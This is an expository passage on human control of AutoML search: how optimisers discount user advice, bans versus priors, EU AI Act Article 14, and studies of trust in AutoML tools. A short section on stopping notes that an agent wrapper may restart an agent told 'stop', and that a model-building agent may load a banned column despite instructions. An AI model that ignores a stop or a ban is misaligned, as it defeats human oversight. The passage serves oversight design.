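Suppose the hospital has a budget of 50 trials for boosted trees. The data scientist thinks a depth of 10 is ten times as likely to be best as a depth of 4, but 4 is actually best. Hvarfner and colleagues set $\beta$ to a tenth of the budget in their experiments, which is 5 here. The belief therefore favours depth 10 by a factor of $10^{5/n}$. The expected improvements in the table are invented, and they change as the search learns about each depth.

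| Trial | Expected improvement at depth 4 | Expected improvement at depth 10 | Results favour depth 4 by | Belief favours depth 10 by | Search picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 100,000 | Depth 10 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 2.5 | 10 | Depth 10 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 5 | 3.2 | Depth 4 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 | 1.8 | Depth 4 |

Because of the mistake, the search wastes at least five trials and some of its starting configurations, which πBO also draws from the belief. This is a small loss for the hospital, whose training rounds are short, but it would be a large one for a team that can train a neural network only ten times.

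Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss at trial $n$ is at most $(\max\pi/\min\pi)^{\beta/n}$ times that of ordinary expected improvement. If the user considers the most likely configuration 10 times as likely as the least likely, this factor is 10 at trial 5 and 1.26 at trial 50. If the ratio is a million, the factor is still about 4 at trial 50, the end of the budget. The factor approaches 1 only as the number of trials grows without limit, so the bound gives little protection to a very confident user with a short budget.

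Good advice can greatly improve the search. On one image-recognition task, πBO did better after four trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. The advice was centred on published default settings, which came from earlier tuning, so the comparison leaves out that work. It also uses validation scores, because no separate test data were available.

### Other ways to discount bad advice

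A schedule like πBO's weakens good and bad advice at the same rate. *HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) describes three alternatives: letting incoming results outweigh the advice, testing the advice explicitly, and limiting its influence from the start.

*PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) uses the results so far to decide how much to rely on the user's belief about which configurations are good. It is designed for neural networks, where one full training run takes a lot of computation. It trains many configurations briefly and gives more training only to the best third. It draws new configurations at random, from the user's belief, or from near the best configuration so far. A simpler version that drew half its configurations at random and half from the belief was fairly robust, but never matched the better of the two strategies used alone.

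After an initial phase, PriorBand checks whether the top configurations were more likely under the belief or under the neighbourhood. If a quarter of new configurations are random, and the top ones were three times as likely under the neighbourhood as under the belief, PriorBand draws 56% from the neighbourhood and 19% from the belief. The shares would be reversed if the top ones were three times as likely under the belief, so good advice keeps its influence longer than bad advice.

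*Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which experts compare two options instead of giving probabilities, because they often find comparing easier. In each round, the software offers one candidate that ordinary search would choose and another that also considers the expert's earlier choices. The expert picks one for the next trial. If the earlier choices are few or contradictory, the software gives them less weight.

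The person's view also carries less weight over time. With the settings Adachi and colleagues used, its share in the prediction behind the second candidate is at most $1/(1+0.01t^2)$ in round $t$. This limit is 80% in round 5, 50% in round 10, 20% in round 20 and 6% in round 40. By then, the two candidates are nearly the same, so it hardly matters which one the person picks.

Sometimes a person has an idea only after seeing the first results. *Hyperparameter Optimization via Interacting with Probabilistic Circuits* (Seng, Ventola and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accepts advice at any point in a run. Seng and colleagues also object that methods like πBO may not do what the user asked. In their example with one hyperparameter, the user favored values around 0.3, but the acquisition function led πBO to choose its next trial from a different region. Users can't easily foresee this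 because they don't know the shape of the acquisition function.

Seng and colleagues instead fit a probabilistic circuit, a model of how settings and scores occur together. If the data scientist asks for a tree depth of 4, the circuit computes which other settings are likely, given that depth and a score as good as the best so far. The next trial follows the advice exactly, and later trials use it with a falling probability. If the probability starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 after each trial, it is 35% after ten trials and 12% after 20.

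HAPBO starts from written advice, since few practitioners can state their knowledge as a probability distribution. A language model translates the advice once into a formal description, and a fixed program uses this to compute a belief $\pi(x)$ between 0 and 1. The search multiplies the acquisition value by $1-\alpha+\alpha\pi(x)$, where the trust level $\alpha$ is at most 0.9, so the multiplier never falls below 0.1. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and beliefs of 1 for depth 10 and 0.1 for depth 4, the advice favours depth 10 by a factor of 1.8. That factor is too small to outweigh the results at trial 5 in the example above, so the search would already have moved to depth 4. But the factor is the same in every trial, so bad advice slightly handicaps the search to the end.

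Explicit tests of human advice are also recent. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) presents a method that gradually reduces the influence of human advice. According to Giroux and colleagues, the method also uses the statistical model to reject suspicious advice altogether.

| Method | Source of the advice in tests | Result with good advice | Result with bad advice |
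|---|---|---|---|
| Hvarfner and colleagues | Artificial beliefs and published defaults | Up to ten times closer to the optimum | About equal to ordinary search within 100 trials |
| Mallik and colleagues | Artificial beliefs, the bad one centred on the worst of 50,000 random configurations | As good as or better than the same method without advice on all 12 tasks | Recovered to match the method without advice |
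| Adachi and colleagues | Simulated choices and four battery researchers | Faster than eight other methods on two battery tasks | About equal to ordinary search in a simulation |
| Seng and colleagues | Artificial beliefs from the best and worst of 10,000 random configurations | Median speed-up of 2 to 10 times | Caught up with standard methods in most cases, with 2,000 trials allowed |
| Giroux and colleagues | Descriptions by experts and a language model | Lowest overall loss on 40 tuning tasks | Worst-case loss bound at most ten times that of ordinary search, in theory |

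Several of these papers claim a "no-harm" guarantee, but their proofs only cover the long run, so a hospital that stops after 50 trials can't rely on it. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) says the term means "asymptotic safety behavior", with the person's influence fading as the search goes on. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that early results may be worse than they would be without the person. *LLINBO* (2025) extends the idea to suggestions from a language model and proves that even hostile suggestions don't change how fast the total loss grows in the long run, apart from a logarithmic factor in one variant.

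The tests also provide little evidence of how good real people's advice is. Most of the advice is artificial, and *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) replaces the human with a second optimisation program that has its own risk setting. The four battery researchers are an exception. Their choices sped up the search even for a mixture that none of them knew, and they chose more accurately when the software explained its candidates. But one of them at first relied heavily on the software's suggestions and another always trusted their own preferences, so results from four people may not apply to others.

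### Advice and prohibitions

All these methods let results outweigh what the person says, because the person may be wrong. This is reasonable for a tip about tree depth, but not for an instruction never to use the medication code.

Suppose the data scientist expresses the ban as a belief that pipelines with the code are 1,000 times less likely to be best. With $\beta$ at 5, the penalty is a factor of 1,000 at trial 5, 5.6 at trial 20 and 2 at trial 50. The leak that the ban was meant to prevent inflates the scores of pipelines that use the code, so their expected improvement might be eight times that of the others. The search would then use the code from trial 17, when the penalty falls below eight.

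Raising the penalty only delays this. πBO requires the belief to be positive everywhere, so it can't express a ban. HAPBO's multiplier is at least 0.1, so a pipeline with more than ten times the expected improvement of the alternatives can still be chosen, however strongly the user objects. Giroux and colleagues present this as an advantage because no good configuration is ever out of reach, and it is one when the user is only giving advice.

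A ban therefore has to change the set of options rather than their scores. The simplest way to ban a column is to delete it from the table before the search reads it. Adachi and colleagues list hard constraints as a separate way of using human knowledge. The drawback of a hard constraint is that the search can never show it was a mistake. Hvarfner and colleagues warn that users who narrow the search space may cut out important regions. A data scientist who merely suspects that deep trees are useless should therefore give the search advice instead of banning them.

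The data scientist can decide which kind of control to use by asking whether a better score would change their mind. It would for tree depth, but it shouldn't for the medication code, because the leak makes the score unreliable. A ban on a column for legal or ethical reasons also stands, however much accuracy the model loses.

| The person says | What the system should do | If the scores point the other way |
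|---|---|---|
| "Shallow trees usually work best" | Favour shallow trees | Let the results outweigh the advice |
| "Never use the medication code" | Delete the column | Report the loss in accuracy and keep the ban |
| "A missed patient is twice as bad as a false alarm" | Recalculate every score | Not applicable, as the statement defines the score |
| "Stop" | End the run in a safe state | Stop anyway |

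The system can still help people reconsider a constraint by reporting how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The data scientist could lift the ban, for example, after learning that staff enter the code on admission. But the system must not lift the ban itself, and it should record who set the ban and why, so that a colleague doesn't remove it months later to raise the score.

A written instruction not to use a column may not stop a model-building agent, because the agent writes its own code and may load the column anyway. Giving the agent a copy of the table without the column is safer, as long as it can't access the original.

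A stop command should also work from outside the agent. In the 24-hour sessions that Brilliantov and colleagues ran, the surrounding program prompted the agent to continue whenever it ended a turn. If a person had only typed "stop" into the conversation, the program might have restarted the agent. A reliable stop ends the surrounding program and every job it has started. It doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about what people want, as the robot's cooperation does in the off-switch game.

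Stopping the hospital's search in the middle of a fold loses one short training round, but stopping an agent halfway through replacing the model in service may leave the hospital with no working model. The system should therefore keep the old model running until the new one is ready, and switch back to it if anyone stops the replacement.

### Whether control improves decisions or only acceptance

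Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied a much smaller kind of control in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They paid people for accurate forecasts, such as how well students had done on a standardised test. Participants knew that the algorithm made mistakes and chose between its forecasts and their own. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. Even a limit of a few percentile points was enough, and looser limits made little difference, so participants seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

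In another study, people who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better at forecasting than they were. They were also more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

This makes a small control attractive to a company that sells AutoML software, but the gain in accuracy came from wider use of an algorithm that forecast better than people did. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 15 points on average and the algorithm's by 10. If half the people use the algorithm, the average error is 12.5. If being able to adjust its forecasts persuades three quarters to use it, and their adjustments raise its error to 11, the average error still falls to 12.

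The same effect does harm when the algorithm is worse than people's own judgement. Suppose the algorithm is off by 20 points on average and people are off by 15. If half of them use the algorithm, the average error is 17.5. If adjustments lower the algorithm's error to 19 but three quarters of people now use it, the average error rises to 18.

A data scientist who can move a slider for tree depth may likewise feel more comfortable with P8, but the slider doesn't fix the leak. Controls improve decisions only if they act on the fault and the person using them knows something the system doesn't. Excluding the medication code meets both conditions, and so did the battery researchers' advice. To test whether controls improve decisions or only increase acceptance, an experiment could give people sound and faulty models, with and without the controls.

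### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, makes some of these controls a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- decide not to use the system in a particular situation;
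- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The provider either builds in the necessary measures or specifies which ones the deployer (the organisation using the system) should put in place.

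Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. A general AutoML tool that can predict house prices as well as heart disease is not usually high-risk itself, but a model built with it may be part of a high-risk system. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. If the hospital builds a high-risk system with a bought AutoML tool and uses it under its own name, the hospital is both provider and deployer. The tool's vendor has a more limited duty under Article 25 and must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Vendors of free and open-source tools are largely exempt from this duty.

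Narayanan takes a broader view of hiring software and argues that an AutoML tool itself becomes an "automated employment decision tool", a term from New York City's rules, once someone uses it to develop hiring decisions. Under Article 14, the oversight requirement applies to the resulting hiring system.

Article 14 therefore covers only part of the controls in this section. Under it, a cardiologist must be able to disregard P8's prediction for one patient, and the hospital must be able to switch P8 off. It doesn't require a pause button for the search that built P8, although other articles set rules for risk management and data during development.

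Overriding predictions one at a time is also a poor way to fix a fault in the model. P8 may wrongly treat a new patient's blank medication code as a sign of health. A cardiologist might correct some of these predictions, but the fault would remain until the model was replaced.

The duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, including many medical devices. The hospital's deadline therefore depends on whether its model sorts emergency patients or works as a medical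 device for diagnosis.

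## What experiments show about trust in AutoML tools

Controls help only if people can tell which models need them. Most experiments with AutoML tools have instead measured how much people say they trust the tool or its models, which is easier to measure. The three main experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used older, classical tools. Their findings about human judgement may carry over to model-building agents, but their figures don't measure trust in the tools of 2026.

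### Extra displays and the willingness to deploy

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) began with a pilot in which four graduate students tried commercial tools from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O while thinking aloud. All four said they didn't understand what the tools were doing. The main experiment therefore tested two additions to IBM's tool, AutoAI: charts of how the values in each column are distributed, with written notes, and a diagram of how the tool creates new features.

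The participants were 20 students with some experience of machine learning. They read packets of screenshots rather than operating the tool. The screenshots came from a run that had produced four models for approving loan applications. Every student saw the basic packet and one extended packet, in random order. The extended packet had the charts for ten students and the diagram for the other ten. All packets contained the same accuracy measures, error tables and rankings of important columns.

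| | Basic packet | Extended packet |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Understanding of the tool (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the four models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

At least 13 students must have refused to deploy any of the models when given the basic packet but agreed to deploy one of the same models when given the extended packet. Either they were too cautious with the basic packet or too willing with the extended one. The experiment can't show which, because nobody established whether the models were fit to use.

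The charts may have given the students a good reason for more trust, because someone who looks at the distribution of every column and finds nothing odd has ruled out some faults. The diagram gives a weaker reason, because it shows how the tool searches for features but shows little about whether the resulting model is sound. Yet nine of the ten students who saw the diagram would deploy a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the charts, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

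Drozdal and colleagues conclude that adding any transparency feature raises trust, but they tested only two. They also had no packet with an equally long but uninformative addition, so anything that makes a tool look thorough might have the same effect. Because every student saw both versions, some may also have guessed that the longer one was supposed to be better.

The same students then sorted 27 cards by how important each piece of information was for trust. Performance metrics came first and charts of performance second. How the tool engineered features came 25th, even though the students had given an average trust rating of 4.2 when shown a diagram of it. Their stated needs were therefore a poor guide to what would influence their trust.

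The students ranked seeing how the tool split the data into training and test rows 24th, although the metrics they ranked highest mean little unless that split is right. They may have assumed that a commercial tool splits data correctly, which is fair for a simple random split, but not when one patient has several rows or the data change over time. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) reports that leakage is common in public data-science notebooks and often takes forms that are tedious or difficult to find by hand.

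Drozdal and colleagues point out that their participants were students using the tool for the first time, so the results concern initial trust. The ratings also do not clearly separate willingness to deploy a model from trust in the tool that built it. One participant noted that a person can refuse to deploy an inaccurate model and still trust the tool.

### Professionals who doubted the better models

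Professionals drew the same distinction in the AutoDS experiment by Wang and colleagues. The 30 data scientists, all from one IT company, had up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could from the heart-disease table. Half used AutoDS, and half wrote Python in a notebook that already contained skeleton code. The experiment measured model quality by AUC, which scores how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

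| | AutoDS | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 15 |
| Average number of models built | 8 | 3.1 |
| People who made an error | 0 | 7 |
| Average AUC, without the faulty results | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in deploying the model (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The seven errors were not equally serious. Two people never split the data, so their scores came from rows the model had already seen. Others reported a metric other than the one in the instructions, which is careless but doesn't make the model bad. AutoDS splits the data and calculates the AUC itself, so its users had little chance to make either mistake.

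The AUC comparison leaves out these seven people, so the 0.899 is an average over eight. If the seven also built worse models than the rest, the real gap between the groups is wider than 0.020. If their models were as good and only the reported scores were wrong, leaving them out makes little difference.

The AutoDS users' low confidence seems mistaken, because their models were better and their results contained no errors. The notebook users were more confident, even though seven of the 15 had faulty results. Their average confidence of 3.3 must include those seven, because the published test statistics work out only if it covers all 15 users. The paper doesn't report confidence separately for the seven, so they may have been less sure than the other eight.

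Wang and colleagues suggest that people who write code from the start become invested in their model. If so, the notebook group's confidence came partly from the effort they had put in, which isn't evidence that their models were good.

The AutoDS users also had good reason to be cautious. They had half an hour, 303 patients and no doctor to consult, and one of them wasn't sure about the features the tool had created. The lead in AUC is small too. An AUC near 0.92 for a single model on 63 test patients has a standard deviation of almost 0.04. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the significance test accounts for variation between participants, not between patients. People with the tool tended to reach higher scores on this dataset, but the models might rank differently on new patients.

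A rating of 2.4 for deploying such a model therefore seems about right, and possibly too high. The notebook users had the same reasons for doubt and had more errors, so their confidence looks misplaced.

The AutoDS users' trust in AutoML in general rose from 2.7 before the session to 3.5 after it, and all 15 said they wanted to use the tool in their daily work. However, they hesitated to deploy the model it produced. They may have seen the output as a draft to work on, which would explain both answers.

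Eight of the 15 participants submitted the model with the highest score. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the other seven stayed with an earlier pipeline because they had put effort into it. Since the task was to get the highest AUC, choosing a lower-scoring model counts as under-reliance, although a data scientist in a real project might have good reasons to choose one, such as its simplicity.

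Seven users edited the code AutoDS generated. Two improved the score, two submitted slightly worse models, and three dropped their changes and kept the original. Some edits were meant to test the tool. One user changed a few hyperparameters, saw the score move as expected and felt reassured. That check shows that the code responds to its settings, but a model trained on a column that leaks the target would also pass it.

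In an analysis of 15 people, those who examined more pipelines and spent longer on the leaderboard got higher scores. The analysis fits 11 factors, and 15 people are far too few to separate the factors' effects, so the result is not yet a sound basis for advice to users.

### Explanations for non-experts

*Should a machine be trusted?* (Jenytin, 2021), a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, measured whether people follow a system's advice, which neither earlier experiment did. It reports a randomised trial with 258 online workers. In each of ten tasks, participants saw 28 days of hospital and COVID-19 data from an American state and predicted whether the share of intensive-care beds in use would exceed a given threshold in the following week. They then saw an AutoML system's forecast and gave a final answer. They earned 4 dollars, plus 15 cents for each correct prediction, initial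 or final.

One group saw only the forecast. The other three also got an explanation:

- The system's forecasts for the previous four weeks, next to what had happened.
- The importance of each of the 112 values behind the forecast, calculated with a method based on Shapley values.
- A counterfactual, meaning a slightly altered version of the data for which the system would have given the opposite answer.

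Jenytin measured trust with six statements, such as "I can depend on the AutoML system", and reliance by how often people switched to the system's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Explanation | People | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Initial disagreements | Switched to the system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4.07 | 232 | 62% |
| Past forecasts | 66 | 4.06 | 215 | 60% |
| Importance of each value | 64 | 3.86 | 244 | 50% |
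| Counterfactual | 64 | 4.18 | 228 | 57% |

After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, stated trust differed clearly only between the counterfactual and the importance values. The differences in switching could be due to chance. The counterfactual group stated the most trust but switched slightly less often than the group with no explanation, so ranking these two displays by questionnaire answers would have given the opposite order from ranking them by recorded decisions.

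The kind of explanation accounted for about 4% of the variation in stated trust that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 27% for people's general inclination to trust automated systems. Participants who had used AutoML before had about a third of the odds of switching that other participants had.

The system was right in only six of the ten tasks, yet every group's average trust was close to 4 ("agree"). The participants could not have known how often it was wrong, because they learned the right answers only at the end. Jenytin had deliberately included tasks that the system got wrong and set thresholds that made the answer hard to guess, so the system's usual accuracy may have been higher. He also favoured tasks in which the explanations worked well and put the two most convincing at the beginning and end. The trial found that the explanations had little effect even under these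 favourable conditions.

A switching rate counts every switch as trust, whether the system was right or wrong. Suppose two people each disagree with the system ten times, the system is right in six of those cases, and both people switch six times. The first switches in the six cases where the system is right and gets all ten answers right. The second switches in all four cases where it is wrong and two where it is right, and gets only two answers right. Both have a switching rate of 60%. Each question in the trial had only two possible answers, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the trial's data could have been used to separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones.

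In Jenytin's thesis, participants who switched in fewer than half of their disagreements with the system got an average of 13.1 of 20 predictions right, while those who switched in more than half got 11.5. Jenytin suggests that the first group may have had good reason not to rely on the system. But the 20 predictions include the ten that people made before they saw the system's forecasts, so good forecasters would score higher in any case, and they would also have good reason to switch less often.

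The result for the importance values can therefore be read in two ways. People may have learned from the explanation how unreliable the system was, in which case their lower trust was an improvement, or the 112 coloured values may simply have confused them. To tell which, one would need to know whether that group switched less often only when the system was wrong.

### Assistants that write the analysis

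Newer studies look at assistants based on language models, which write the analysis code and explain the results. In a qualitative study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and Althoff (2023) observed how 22 analysts checked such work using explanations, code, charts and interactive tables.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review eight analyses of a television company's sales, and recorded which flaws they found. The language model Llama 3.1 had produced the analyses, and each contained at least one real flaw. The participants saw a description of the method and results but not the code. Each task included a note that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

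The ten participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws, and each missed some that could lead to bad decisions. In one task, the assistant had to find the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars but tested only 1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another, it recommended one of two models because its mean squared error, about 134 million, was lower. The square root, about 11,600, would be the typical error in the units of the sales data, but a reader can't tell whether that is good without a baseline or the usual level of sales. One participant praised the idea of comparing two models and found no obvious deficiency, while a chief marketing officer objected that there was nothing to back up the results.

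Virk and Liu then divided the description into clear steps for 18 new participants and, for half of each person's tasks, also listed two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine people noticed the missing prices when they saw only the steps, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results don't suggest that adding more information always helps.

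The participants knew they were looking for mistakes, so people who receive an analysis in their ordinary work may well find fewer, though they might find more in data from their own company. The study also can't measure under-reliance, because it included no sound analysis that someone could wrongly reject.

People with the right expertise do catch serious errors. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), an expert reviewer objected that an agent had "discovered" triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as the top predictor of metabolic syndrome. High triglycerides are part of the definition of that syndrome, so this was leakage. Another reviewer rejected the main claims of an analysis that ran 159 statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. These comments show which errors the experts noticed, but calculating a detection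 rate would also require knowing which errors they missed.

Expert approval also has limits when the method has no obvious error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing personas analysed the same datasets and got different results. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics, who didn't know that an agent had done the work, then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. In 31 of the 40, at least two reviewers found no major error. A reviewer who sees only one defensible analysis can't tell that a different reasonable choice would have changed the answer. The hospital has the same problem if a reviewer approves P8 without seeing P4.

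In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers search for planted errors in a paper that an agent wrote, and the experiment compares reviewers who have an audit agent with reviewers who don't. A language model proposed 25 errors per paper and graded them as easy, medium or hard. The experimenters then removed duplicates and errors that nobody could find in the time available. Because they know the number and location of the errors, they can calculate a detection rate. However, the participants' task is to find errors, which is different from deciding whether to use a model.

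### More trust and more accurate trust

The AutoML experiments and the studies of AutoAIViz and XAutoML measured trust without using a set of models known to be good or bad. Two of the three main experiments involved researchers from IBM, which made the tools being tested, and the third, Jenytin's, involved an adviser from MindsDB, which supplied the AutoML system. A vendor benefits from higher trust even when it is undeserved, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

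Research on other AI systems gives little reason to assume that making a system more transparent makes people's trust in it more accurate. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes the evidence that transparency improves trust as limited, whether the transparency comes from a simple model, explanations or letting users inspect the system's behaviour. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misused tools for interpreting models and trusted the results too much. Looking at examples doesn't always help either. According to *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), people in an earlier experiment missed serious problems in a collection of newsgroup posts even after looking at many of the model's mistakes.

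Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a general willingness to accept models from the ability to tell good ones from bad. If people accept a share $H$ of the sound models and a share $F$ of the faulty ones, their sensitivity is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that $z(0.50)=0$ and $z(0.70)\approx0.52$. A value of zero means that people accept sound and faulty models equally often. The table compares three invented displays, tested on equal numbers of sound and faulty models.

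| Display | Sound models accepted | Faulty models accepted | All models accepted | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 70% | 50% | 60.0% | 0.52 |
| Leaderboard and a reassuring diagram | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 0.51 |
| Leaderboard and a leakage warning | 85% | 30% | 57.5% | 1.56 |

If a study measured only acceptance, the diagram would rank highest, although people who see it are no better at telling good models from bad. The leakage warning would rank lowest, because it slightly reduces overall acceptance. Drozdal and colleagues found that 16 of 20 students would deploy a model, up from 3, but this increase could reflect either better judgment of models or more willingness to accept them regardless of quality.

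More trust without better judgement can still reduce losses if most models are sound. Suppose accepting a faulty model causes a loss of 100 and rejecting a sound one causes a loss of 20. If one model in ten is faulty, the average loss per model is 10.4 with the leaderboard alone, 9.7 with the diagram and 5.7 with the warning. If half are faulty, the losses are 28, 36.5 and 16.5. The diagram leads to greater losses than the leaderboard alone once more than about 13% of the models are faulty, and users rarely know that share. The warning is better than the leaderboard alone at any share, because users who see it accept more sound models and fewer faulty ones.

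A model-building agent can also raise trust by stating how confident it is. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared the conclusions agents drew from real data with those they drew from data whose associations the experimenters had destroyed. The agents sometimes reported a strong relationship in the altered data, and their stated confidence was only weakly related to how well the evidence stood out from noise. Users would therefore gain little accuracy by trusting an agent more when it sounds more certain.

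### A study that would measure appropriate reliance

In a better experiment, people would accept or reject finished AutoML runs, some of which contain a known fault. The experimenters could build a sound model for each of eight datasets, then make a second version of each model that differs only in having a single fault. Each type of fault would appear in the faulty models for two of the datasets.

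| Planted fault | How to plant it | Evidence a careful reviewer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking column | Add a code that staff enter after the diagnosis | Most of the blanks belong to healthy patients |
| Related rows | Put visits by the same patient in both training and test data | The same patient numbers in both sets |
| Wrong target | Replace the diagnosis with a doctor's suspicion at admission | The description of the target column |
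| Poor results for one group | Remove most of the ill women from the training data | The error rates for men and women |

Each participant would judge one run from each dataset, four sound and four faulty, and never see both twins. The order of the runs and which twin each participant saw would be random, and participants would not be told how many runs were faulty.

Outside experts should first check that the planted faults are fair, because a fault they can't agree on would be useless for scoring other people. *Tampered ML* (2026) has a suitable procedure. It inserts a realistic flaw into a published experiment, such as tuning hyperparameters on the test set, and shows people the original and altered designs side by side. People pick the sounder design, then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is valid, ambiguous or invalid.

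Experiments should also include faults of different sizes, because using only large ones would make reviewers look better than they are. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in models that predict death or dependency and had a language model look for them by querying the models. In all three runs, the language model found a reversed effect of unconsciousness, which changed predictions for only 1% of patients but by a large amount. It never found a reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble perceiving where things are), which changed predictions for 18% of patients but by much less. The same project fixed its plan and judging rules before training any models and sealed the list of flaws, and a study with human reviewers should do the same.

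The participants would see one of three displays: a leaderboard, the leaderboard with a detailed but irrelevant diagram, or the leaderboard with data warnings, a baseline and results by subgroup. Drozdal and colleagues' experiment did not include an irrelevant diagram for comparison. If the diagram raises trust as much as the third display does, the increase has little to do with how informative the display is.

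Participants would accept or reject each run and give their reason before rating their trust. The reason matters because someone might reject a model with data leakage only because they dislike boosted trees. Participants should be paid for correct decisions and lose more for accepting a faulty model than for rejecting a sound one. They should also be able to open the data and run the code, as they could at work.

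*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that some researchers measure reliance by how often users agree with incorrect outputs. That measure alone would give a perfect score to someone who rejects everything, so a study must report both the share of sound runs rejected and the share of faulty runs accepted. It should also compare trust ratings for the sound and faulty versions of each run. If people rate the faulty version as highly as the sound one, their trust doesn't reflect quality, however high or low the ratings are.

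Suppose the warnings lower acceptance of faulty runs from 50% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level, the study needs about 90 judgements of faulty runs per display if the judgements are independent. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike, and a correlation of 0.2 between them raises the number to about 144, or 37 people per display and 111 in total. That total is several times the size of the AutoDS experiment but less than half the size of Jenytin's trial.

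A version for model-building agents would let participants question the agent before deciding. One run could use data with a shuffled target column, so that the correct conclusion is that the other columns can't predict the target. A first session can measure only initial trust, so the experimenters should also invite participants back after they have used the tool for several weeks and learned how its models performed.

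The results would also show how often a person corrects a wrong choice ($h$) and how often they change a right one to a wrong one ($s$). An AutoML system needs both rates to decide whether to ask a person. With the invented leaderboard figures, $h$ is 0.50 and $s$ is 0.30. If either error carries a penalty of 100 and a question carries a penalty of 8, the system should ask when its confidence is below 0.53. With the leakage warning, $h$ rises to 0.70 and $s$ falls to 0.15, which raises the threshold to 0.73. The reassuring diagram lowers the threshold from 0.53 to 0.49, because people who accept more of what they see correct fewer mistakes.

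## The people who take over: practice, skill and attention

An AutoML system that asks for help also has to choose whom to ask. In the hospital, only the ward staff know when they enter the medication code. The data scientist can find out, and knows what to do with the answer. The cardiologist may know neither, but is the right person to say how much worse a missed patient is than a false alarm. Someone who can answer for the hospital needs to choose between the two versions of P8 that treat women differently. If every question goes to whoever started the search, that person will often have to guess.

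### What people want to keep

In May 2020, Wang and colleagues surveyed 217 people at a multinational IT company about the stages of data-science projects they had worked on. Most had no automation (L0). For the future, averaged over the stages, 42% chose L2, where the system suggests and the person directs, 22% chose L3, where the system directs, and 14% chose full automation.

| Role | Preferred automation |
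|---|---|
| Data scientists | L2 or L3 in most stages |
| Engineers who deploy and run models | Full automation mainly for deployment, a person involved elsewhere |
| Domain experts and non-technical staff | L3 or L4 in most stages |
| All roles | Little automation when gathering requirements |

Domain experts like automation, but they may still want to be involved in a project, mostly in its early stages, where they do most of their work. A doctor would expect to be asked what the target column means, but would have little use for a question about tree depth. People in every role wanted requirements gathering to stay largely manual, and many of the questions that can't be answered with a score come up at that stage.

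The percentages are rough because the participants were volunteers, recruited mainly through the company's chat channels, and only 75 of the 217 finished the survey. Most of them worked without automation, so they were also describing what they expected to like, which may differ from what they would do when using a tool.

### What users of AutoML did in practice

Three interview studies come closer to practice. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work, between October 2019 and March 2020. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 analysts and managers. Of these, 8 used AutoML actively, 10 were experimenting with it, and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users from May to July 2022. All three studies describe earlier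 tools, which searched for models but couldn't write and run a whole project.

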